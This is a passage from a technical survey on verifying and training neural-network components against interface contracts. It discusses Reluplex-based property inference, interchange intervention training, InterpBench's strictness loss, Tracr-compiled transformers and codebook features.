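Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, did place an interface in the middle of a network. To prove that every input satisfying A leads to an output satisfying B (here A and B are conditions, not components), they look for a condition σ on a hidden layer and prove two smaller statements:

A ⇒ σ and σ ⇒ B.

The condition σ lists which neurons in the layer are on and which are off. Gopinath and colleagues find candidate conditions by training a decision tree on recorded activations, then check them with Reluplex, an exact verifier for ReLU networks.

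The test network, from ACAS Xu, has six hidden layers of 50 neurons. One property requires the network to report no conflict in a certain region where the other aircraft is far away. Proving this directly took about 31 minutes. With a condition on the fifth layer, the proof took 7 minutes: 2 for the part before the interface and 5 for the part after it. The second part required fixing the state of 48 of the layer's 50 neurons, so the condition was very narrow.

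For another property, direct verification was still running after 12 hours. The best condition on the fifth layer covered only 5,276 of the 7,618 training inputs in the region, so the proof could not rely on that condition alone and had to treat the inputs it missed separately. An interface simplifies a proof only if a single condition holds for every activation that reaches it and is strong enough to prove what is required of the later layers. Ordinary training does not ensure that such a condition exists at any given layer.

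These conditions resemble component contracts more closely than anything Hadad and colleagues prove, since each half has its own guarantee and whether σ holds for an activation doesn't depend on what produced it. But σ has no counterpart in a program. It groups activations that lead to the same advice, without assigning them a value that another component could use for a different purpose. *Prophecy* (2025) is a tool that automates this kind of inference.

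### Why verification is hard

Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case in a time that grows reasonably with the size of the network. The reason is that ReLU neurons can evaluate logic. For inputs of 0 or 1, ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1) is 1 exactly when the two inputs differ, and other small groups of neurons compute "and" and "or". A verifier that could always quickly find an input with output 1 could therefore also quickly solve any logical formula, which most computer scientists believe to be impossible. (The 2-SAT formulas in Palumbo and colleagues' experiment are an easy special case.)

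Contracts don't change this, since each component is a network too, but they can make the worst case much smaller. The ACAS Xu network has 300 hidden neurons, which allow up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, on/off patterns. Splitting it into six components of 50 neurons would leave at most about 7 × 10¹⁵ patterns in total for each round of queries. Real verifiers examine only a tiny fraction of the patterns in either case. The gain also depends on having an interface that separates the components, and each combination of program values needs its own query.

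Transformers are also harder to verify because attention multiplies activations by one another, and standard normalisation involves a square root and a division. Neither is piecewise linear, the form that exact verifiers handle well, so Somani replaced or removed both. Finding one proven circuit took ten minutes in Hadad and colleagues' MNIST network, which has 10,479 parameters, whereas a language model has billions.

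### Is statistical evidence enough?

Given these difficulties, one could settle for testing. For large networks, when Gopinath and colleagues can't prove that a condition on a layer always leads to the desired output, they suggest accepting evidence that it does so with at least a certain probability. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case assumptions about unexplained parts with estimates of what typically happens. If errors in real networks rarely combine in the worst way, a method that assumes they do will reject many components that work well.

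Proofs are also easy to overrate. Somani's proofs cover 1,280 prompts and small boxes around certain activations, and those of Hadad and colleagues cover small changes to a few images. Neither set covers every input a user might supply. A test on 80,000 random inputs may be more informative for that user, if those inputs resemble the ones the network will receive.

The sampled circuits show where this reasoning fails. They agreed with their networks on all the examples used to find them, but on MNIST four in five failed within a tiny distance of those examples. Such failures may be rare among random inputs, but that rate no longer applies when someone searches for a failure, as a verifier does. Optimising for a high score may also lead to such inputs without anyone intending it.

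The case for proof is stronger for a component contract than for a whole network, because the contract's users don't know which activations the component will receive. Test results for B apply only to the activations that the current A produces.

Păsăreanu and colleagues point out that one can also test some components and verify others, although the result for the whole is then only empirical. In the chain that adds ten digits, suppose a verifier proves that the last component works whenever the running total it receives is within 0.3 of the right value, and suppose the total is that close in all of 80,000 random tests. With 95% confidence, the chain is then wrong for at most about 0.0037% of random choices of the first nine digits. An end-to-end test would give a similar figure, but the proof covers every value of the last digit, so someone who chooses only that digit, without knowing the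 others, can't raise the error rate. Someone who later replaces the last component needs 820 new queries and can keep the test results for the other eight.

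## Training or compiling networks to meet the contract

Ordinary training does not select for components that meet a contract, which is partly why contracts are hard to find and prove afterward. Someone who controls how the network is made can try to build the contract into it. Both sides of each interface must share a fixed abstraction map, each component must compute its program step under that map, and no information may bypass the interfaces. These requirements must hold for every admissible activation, including those that never occurred in training. Existing methods satisfy different subsets of them.

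### Training on the interchange test

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, train the network on the interchange test itself, a method they call interchange intervention training. For a program variable V, the loss is

L = the sum over all bases b and sources s of Loss(P(b, s), N(b, s)),

where P(b, s) is the program's output on b with V fixed to its value on s, and N(b, s) is the network's output after the matching swap. Distributed alignment search leaves the network's weights alone and looks for the right cell. Here the analyst chooses the cell and gradient descent changes the weights.

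Suppose that in the addition network A writes h = x + y + αz and B returns h + βz, with α = β = 0.5. The network gets every ordinary sum right because α + β = 1. With base (1,2,3) and source (4,5,6), A writes 9 + 3 = 12 on the source, and B returns 12 + 1.5 = 13.5. The program returns 12, so the squared error is 2.25.

Training reduces this loss by backpropagating the error. In B, β multiplies the base's z, so the derivative with respect to β is 2 × 1.5 × 3 = 9. The error then passes through the copied activation into the source run, where α multiplies the source's z, so the derivative with respect to α is 2 × 1.5 × 6 = 18. If only these two weights change, a step with learning rate 0.01 lowers α to 0.32 and β to 0.41, and the same swap then gives 12.15.

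The step also makes the network's ordinary answers less accurate. Since α + β is now 0.73, the network returns 5.19 on (1,2,3) instead of 6. Later steps correct this because the sum includes pairs in which base and source are the same input. One can also add the ordinary training loss. Over all pairs, the loss is zero only when α = 0 and β = 1, so that A writes x + y and B adds z.

#### Three tasks

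Geiger and colleagues' first task uses images of four handwritten digits in a grid. The top-left digit determines which of the other three the network should report. Some digits never appear in certain positions in the training images (for example, 1, 2 and 3 never appear at the top right), but they do in the test images. The program has one variable for each digit, and Geiger and colleagues aligned each variable with one quadrant of an early layer in a standard image network.

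They compared their method with two others that also use the program. Multi-task training adds small linear classifiers that must predict each digit from its cell. Data augmentation creates new training images by swapping quadrants between existing ones.

| Training | Correct answers on test images | IIA on test images |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0% | 20.6% |
| Multi-task | 0% | 20.5% |
| Data augmentation | 90.9% | 92.0% |
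| Interchange, each quadrant only with itself | 0.1% | 16.9% |
| Interchange, also between quadrants | 93.9% | 94.9% |
| Interchange between quadrants, plus multi-task | 96.0% | 96.6% |

All six networks answered more than 99% of training images correctly. The fourth also had an IIA of 99.5% on those images, so it had met its training objective. But the later layers had never received a code for 1, 2 or 3 from the top-right cell, and they failed when they received one.

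Swapping between quadrants removed most of this failure. For example, a swap puts the code for a bottom-left 2 into the top-right cell and requires the network to treat it as a 2 there, which pushes the four cells towards one common code. This partly achieves a shared abstraction map, though nobody chooses the map in advance. Swapping also trains the later layers on admissible activations that the training images would never have produced in that cell.

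The second task was to navigate a grid in response to commands such as "walk to the small red circle". Combining interchange training with multi-task training worked best on all four kinds of new test case. The network produced exactly the right actions in 80% of cases with new combinations of colour and shape, but in only 15% of cases where the target lay in a new direction. IIA was 71% and 12% respectively.

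For the third task, Geiger and colleagues returned to the sentences with quantifiers and negations, on which BERT had only partly matched the program. Interchange training brought ordinary accuracy and IIA to nearly 100%, as long as the variable was in the sixth layer or later. Data augmentation also produced perfect answers, but its very low IIA showed that the network had learned the task without learning the program.

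#### Why a low loss is not a proof

Geiger and colleagues prove that if the loss is zero, the program is a causal abstraction of the network. The loss is a sum of terms that can't be negative, so when it is zero, every term is zero and every swap gives the right output. The converse does not hold. In their smallest example, a network that computes "and", one training step raised IIA from 81.25% to 100% while the loss stayed above zero.

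Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, which is −ln p when the network gives the right answer probability p. This loss is never exactly zero, but a total below ln 2 (about 0.69) over all pairs guarantees that every swap succeeds. If a swap fails, the network prefers a wrong answer, so p is at most 1/2 and that pair alone adds at least ln 2 to the total.

To rule out any wrong pair among the addition network's million, the average loss would have to be below 0.00000069. An average of 0.001 would look excellent during training but allows up to 1,442 wrong pairs. For the chain that adds ten digits, the average over 10²⁰ pairs would have to be below about 7 × 10⁻²¹, and checking this would require computing the loss on every pair.

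A loss of zero establishes no more than a perfect IIA does, so training won't necessarily correct compensating offsets in A and B. Geiger and colleagues also train on one program variable at a time, so the loss does not test joint swaps of several variables.

Unlike interchange training, multi-task training requires the cell to hold a value that its classifiers can read. By itself, it does not make the rest of the network use that value, as its score of 0% shows. Geiger and colleagues train the classifiers together with the network, so the map is still a product of training. Choosing the classifiers' weights beforehand and freezing them would provide an agreed map.

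### Penalising parts outside the program

Interchange training never swaps activations outside the program's cells. Suppose B reads z from a leftover neuron u instead of the cell assigned to z in the contract. Swapping S from (4,5,6) into (1,2,3) leaves u at its base value, so the output is still the correct 9 + 3 = 12 and the loss is zero. But swapping only u gives 3 + 6 = 9, when the output should stay at 6 because u doesn't correspond to any program variable.

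Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, add a penalty for this, which they call the strictness loss:

L_strict = the sum over b and s of Loss(y_b, N_u(b, s)),

where y_b is the correct output for the base and N_u(b, s) is the network's output after it receives u from the source. In the example, with squared error, this pair adds (9 − 6)² = 9. Training combines this penalty with the interchange loss and the ordinary loss.

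Gupta and colleagues used the method to train 86 small transformers whose programs are known, so that other researchers can test interpretability methods on them. Most perform simple operations on sequences of numbers, such as doubling each number or checking whether it is prime. Others process text, for example by removing repeated words or detecting spam keywords. A component is a whole attention head or a whole feedforward layer (the layer of neurons that follows attention). Each model also has some attention heads that its program doesn't use.

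#### How well the penalty works

Gupta and colleagues trained their 16 main models until every swap in a validation set succeeded, both for parts in the program and for parts outside it. Some of the models they added later fall just short of 100%. For example, one that counts how often each word occurs succeeds on 99.92% of swaps of program variables and 99.62% of swaps of other parts.

On test data, Gupta and colleagues then swapped each outside part separately and counted how often the answer changed. In 14 of the 16 models, no outside part changed more than 1% of answers, and the largest effects in the other two were 4% and 9%. In networks trained without the penalty, outside parts had much larger effects. They also ran the same test on GPT-2 small, using its published circuit for naming who receives a gift. Swapping a part of that circuit changed 2.8% of answers on average, compared with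 0.9% for a part outside it, though some outside parts mattered more than some inside ones.

The models do worse when all outside parts change at once. When Gupta and colleagues replaced every outside part with its average activation, two of the 14 classification models still answered everything correctly, but seven fell below 90% accuracy, and one that only copies its input fell to 63%. A model that reports what fraction of the words so far are "x" scored 0% when its answers had to be within 0.05 of the correct value, and 84% when they had to be within 0.25, a quarter of the whole range.

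Gupta and colleagues suggest that these failures occur because so many simultaneous changes push the activations outside their normal range. If so, a contract could declare the averages inadmissible. The outside parts may also back one another up, so that each one appears irrelevant while the others work. To discourage such backups in the later models, Gupta and colleagues changed the penalty so that each outside part has a 50% chance of being included in a swap, and all the selected parts change together. This makes every set of outside parts equally likely, but 20 parts form more than a million sets, and training can try each set on only a few pairs of inputs.

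Setting a single outside part to zero can also change many answers, up to 100% in one model. The penalty allows an outside part to contribute the same amount on every input, and setting the part to zero removes that contribution. This doesn't violate a contract whose assumption covers only the part's normal activations, but it means one can't simply delete the part.

Strict training therefore does much more to prevent bypasses than interchange training does, but its evidence still comes from sampled swaps. It also doesn't specify how a model encodes values. Two models trained on the same program may store a count differently, so a component from one would probably not work in the other.

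### Compiling the program into weights

A compiler avoids both problems because it writes the weights directly. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) translates programs into the weights of a working transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. Operations that move information between positions in the text become attention heads, and operations at a single position become feedforward layers.

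The compiler first works out which values each program variable can take. It then translates every operation independently, assigns the resulting parts to layers, and gives each variable a subspace of the residual stream that no other variable uses. A variable with a list of possible values gets one dimension per value, with 1 in the dimension for the current value and 0 in the others.

For the addition program, suppose attention heads have already brought the three digits to the same position. The step S = x + y then becomes a lookup table. Let x_i be 1 if x = i and 0 otherwise, and similarly for y_j. One way to build the table uses a neuron for each pair of digits:

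n_ij = ReLU(x_i + y_j − 1).

On x = 4 and y = 5, the neuron for (4, 5) computes 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. A neuron that matches only one of the digits computes 0, and one that matches neither also outputs 0 because ReLU replaces its −1 with 0. Each neuron has an output weight of 1 to the dimension for its sum, so the neuron for (4, 5) writes 1 to the dimension for S = 9. The second step works the same way, with 19 × 10 = 190 neurons.

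Both components meet their contracts by construction. The compiler fixes the code for S before it writes either table, and B has zero weights on everything except S and z. The tables have 100 and 190 entries, matching the number of cases in the two contracts, and they also work for combinations that no run produces. Lindner and colleagues note that the compiler's list of possible values for a variable sometimes includes values that never occur, in which case the tables cover activations that are admissible but unreachable.

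Some compiled operations are only approximate. For numerical variables, the compiler divides the input range into small intervals and assigns an output to each, much like the staircase R. An attention head also gives some weight to words it should ignore. By default, this weight is about e⁻¹⁰⁰ (4 × 10⁻⁴⁴) times that of a selected word, too small to matter in ordinary computer arithmetic.

Being exact on the agreed codes also doesn't provide a tolerance margin. If the dimension for S = 9 holds 0.9 instead of 1, the table above passes the error on and writes 0.9 for the answer. To remove such errors, one could replace each neuron in B with a pair:

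[ReLU(t − 1.3) − ReLU(t − 1.7)] / 0.4, where t = S_s + z_k.

This is exactly 1 when t is at least 1.7 and exactly 0 when t is at most 1.3. Every coordinate of S and z can then be wrong by up to 0.15 without affecting the answer, but this requires 380 neurons instead of 190.

#### Size and realism

Lookup tables make compiled networks large. The compiled addition program uses 290 neurons and 77 dimensions for its five variables, whereas a linear network could add the digits with a few weights. A table needs one neuron for each combination of values, just as a verifier needs one query for each, so combining two words from a large vocabulary would take billions of neurons. Lindner and colleagues do not expect anyone to compile a full language model, since RASP is built for exact algorithms and can't express steps that make one word somewhat more likely than another. The compiled models also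 omit normalisation layers.

Lindner and colleagues made the models smaller by compressing the residual stream with a learned matrix while keeping all other weights frozen. Their program for computing the fraction of "x" tokens needed 6 dimensions instead of 14. The training loss also penalised differences between the compressed and original activations at every layer, so it should have preserved the codes.

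For a sorting program, the compressed model sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original model's, where 1 would mean that they point in the same direction. The original uses a separate dimension for each position a number might move to, while the compressed model apparently stores the position as a single number. Lindner and colleagues started from a model that met its contract exactly, so this result shows that further training can replace the specified encoding with another that works about as well.

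The models that Gupta and colleagues trained are a compromise between compiled and ordinary networks. Most use a compiled transformer as the program but learn their own weights, which look much more like those of an ordinary trained network. They lose the compiled version's exactness and fixed codes.

### Codebooks as discrete interfaces

A network that learns from data can also have a finite list of codes at its interfaces. In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) add a learned list of vectors, called a codebook, to the output of attention heads or feedforward layers. The network then replaces each activation there with the sum of the k codebook vectors closest to it in direction.

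When k is 1, this makes the tolerance regions explicit. Each region contains the activations closest to one code, and whatever reads the interface receives the code itself, so small errors disappear. If B read nothing else, one could check its contract by running it on every code. But no forbidden zone separates neighbouring regions, so a tiny change near a boundary can select a different code. A contract would still have to require A to keep its activations away from the boundaries.

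Tamkin and colleagues measured the loss in performance on an artificial task. A machine with 100 states moves at random from each state to one of ten others, and a small transformer has to continue the sequence of state numbers. The table shows how often the transformer generates a permitted move.

| Location of codebooks | Codes active at once | Codes in each codebook | Permitted moves |
|---|---|---|---|
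| None | – | – | 96.8% |
| Attention heads | 1 | 2,000 | 96.4% |
| Attention heads and feedforward layers | 1 | 10,000 | 63.7% |
| Attention heads and feedforward layers | 4 | 2,000 | 76.3% |
| Attention heads and feedforward layers | 16 | 20,000 | 91.5% |
| Attention heads and feedforward layers | 128 | 20,000 | 95.8% |

The strictest interface, with one code everywhere, loses a third of the accuracy. Allowing more codes restores the accuracy but makes a complete check impossible, because choosing 4 codes from 2,000 already gives about 665 billion combinations.

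Codebooks also reduce accuracy in language models. With 8 codes per attention head, a model with 410 million parameters predicted the next token correctly 46.7% of the time, down from 50.5% without codebooks. A model with 160 million parameters and no codebooks matched the larger model's reduced accuracy.

Researchers have to work out what each code in a codebook means after training. In the artificial task, Tamkin and colleagues found codes that correspond to single states. When such a code is active, the machine is in that state 97% of the time on average. When they replaced these codes in the feedforward layers with codes for another state, the network predicted moves from the new state. Changing the code in only one layer had a much smaller effect, because several layers carry the same information.

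Codebooks do not prevent bypasses either. Tamkin and colleagues add the codes to the residual stream rather than replacing the stream with them, so a later component reads the sum of the original input and what many earlier components wrote. Its contract has to cover all of these combinations.

### Specifying only the outputs

All the training methods that use a program need someone to write it first. Muratore and Mathis's method needs only a list of answers and a rule for swaps. The network stays frozen, so the method finds an interface but does not make the components conform to one.

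In one task, a model answers multiple-choice questions, and the variable is the position of the right option. The user lists the labels in order, for example X, C, P and A, and specifies that after a swap the model should choose the position it chose on the source question. The expected result comes from the model's own probabilities, even on questions it gets wrong.

This separates two components that a test against correct answers would mix together. Suppose one component computes the position of the right option and another writes the label at that position. If the first computes the wrong position, the second should still write the label there. On science questions where the model's source answer was wrong, the swapped model gave the same wrong answer 85.9% of the time with a subspace trained on the model's own probabilities, and 72.1% with one trained on the correct answers. The method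 gives useful evidence about the second component, but it can't show that the first meets its contract, because the declaration doesn't specify which position is right.

When Muratore and Mathis copied the position from a question with digit labels into one with letter labels, the model followed it in 92% to 96% of cases. When they copied it from letters to digits, the model followed it in only 45% to 49% of cases, although it answers 95% of questions with digit labels correctly. They conclude that the model does not rely on this subspace alone when the labels are digits. A contract for the component that writes the label would therefore have to exclude digit labels or declare another input.

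Muratore and Mathis can also request a value without a source input, using a second learned map that calculates how to change the subspace so that the model gives the requested answer. This works 94.8% of the time for multiple-choice questions and 63.7% of the time for the carry in addition, where chance is 50%. The second map resembles a concretization map, but the change it makes depends on the model's current answer as well as the requested value, so it doesn't give each value a fixed code that a replacement component could write.

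### Replacing and separately training components

The practical test of a contract is to install a component built separately from the rest of the network. Nanda and colleagues replaced parts of a modular-addition transformer with idealised versions and found that this could improve its performance. Lindner and colleagues, who cite the experiment, consider this strong evidence for the explanation behind the replacement. In contract terms, the remaining components work at least as well with the ideal codes as with the slightly inaccurate ones they received in training.

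That isn't always so. In Palumbo and colleagues' 2-SAT model, replacing the parser changed about 4% of answers even though the original activations decoded perfectly. In Somani's smaller model, retraining after a program was installed restored the right answers by bypassing the program. The old components must therefore be able to work with a new component's codes, and if they continue to train, something has to stop them from bypassing it.

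Lindner and colleagues suggest replacing their compiler's handwritten layers with layers trained in isolation and then assembled. A contract specifies what each layer would have to learn. For the addition network, one could train A on all 100 pairs of digits to write a number within 0.1 of their sum, and train B separately on every digit z combined with numbers drawn at random from within 0.3 of each possible sum. Neither needs activations from the other, and the difference between 0.1 and 0.3 leaves room for later changes to A.

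This differs from interchange training because the designers choose the map, so A and B can't learn a private offset between them, and because B trains on the full range of inputs its assumption allows, not only on what one version of A writes. A low training loss would still be only an average, so a verifier would then have to run the 100 or 190 queries needed to prove each component's contract. Because B would be a small network with two inputs, those proofs should be far easier than for a component taken from a language model.
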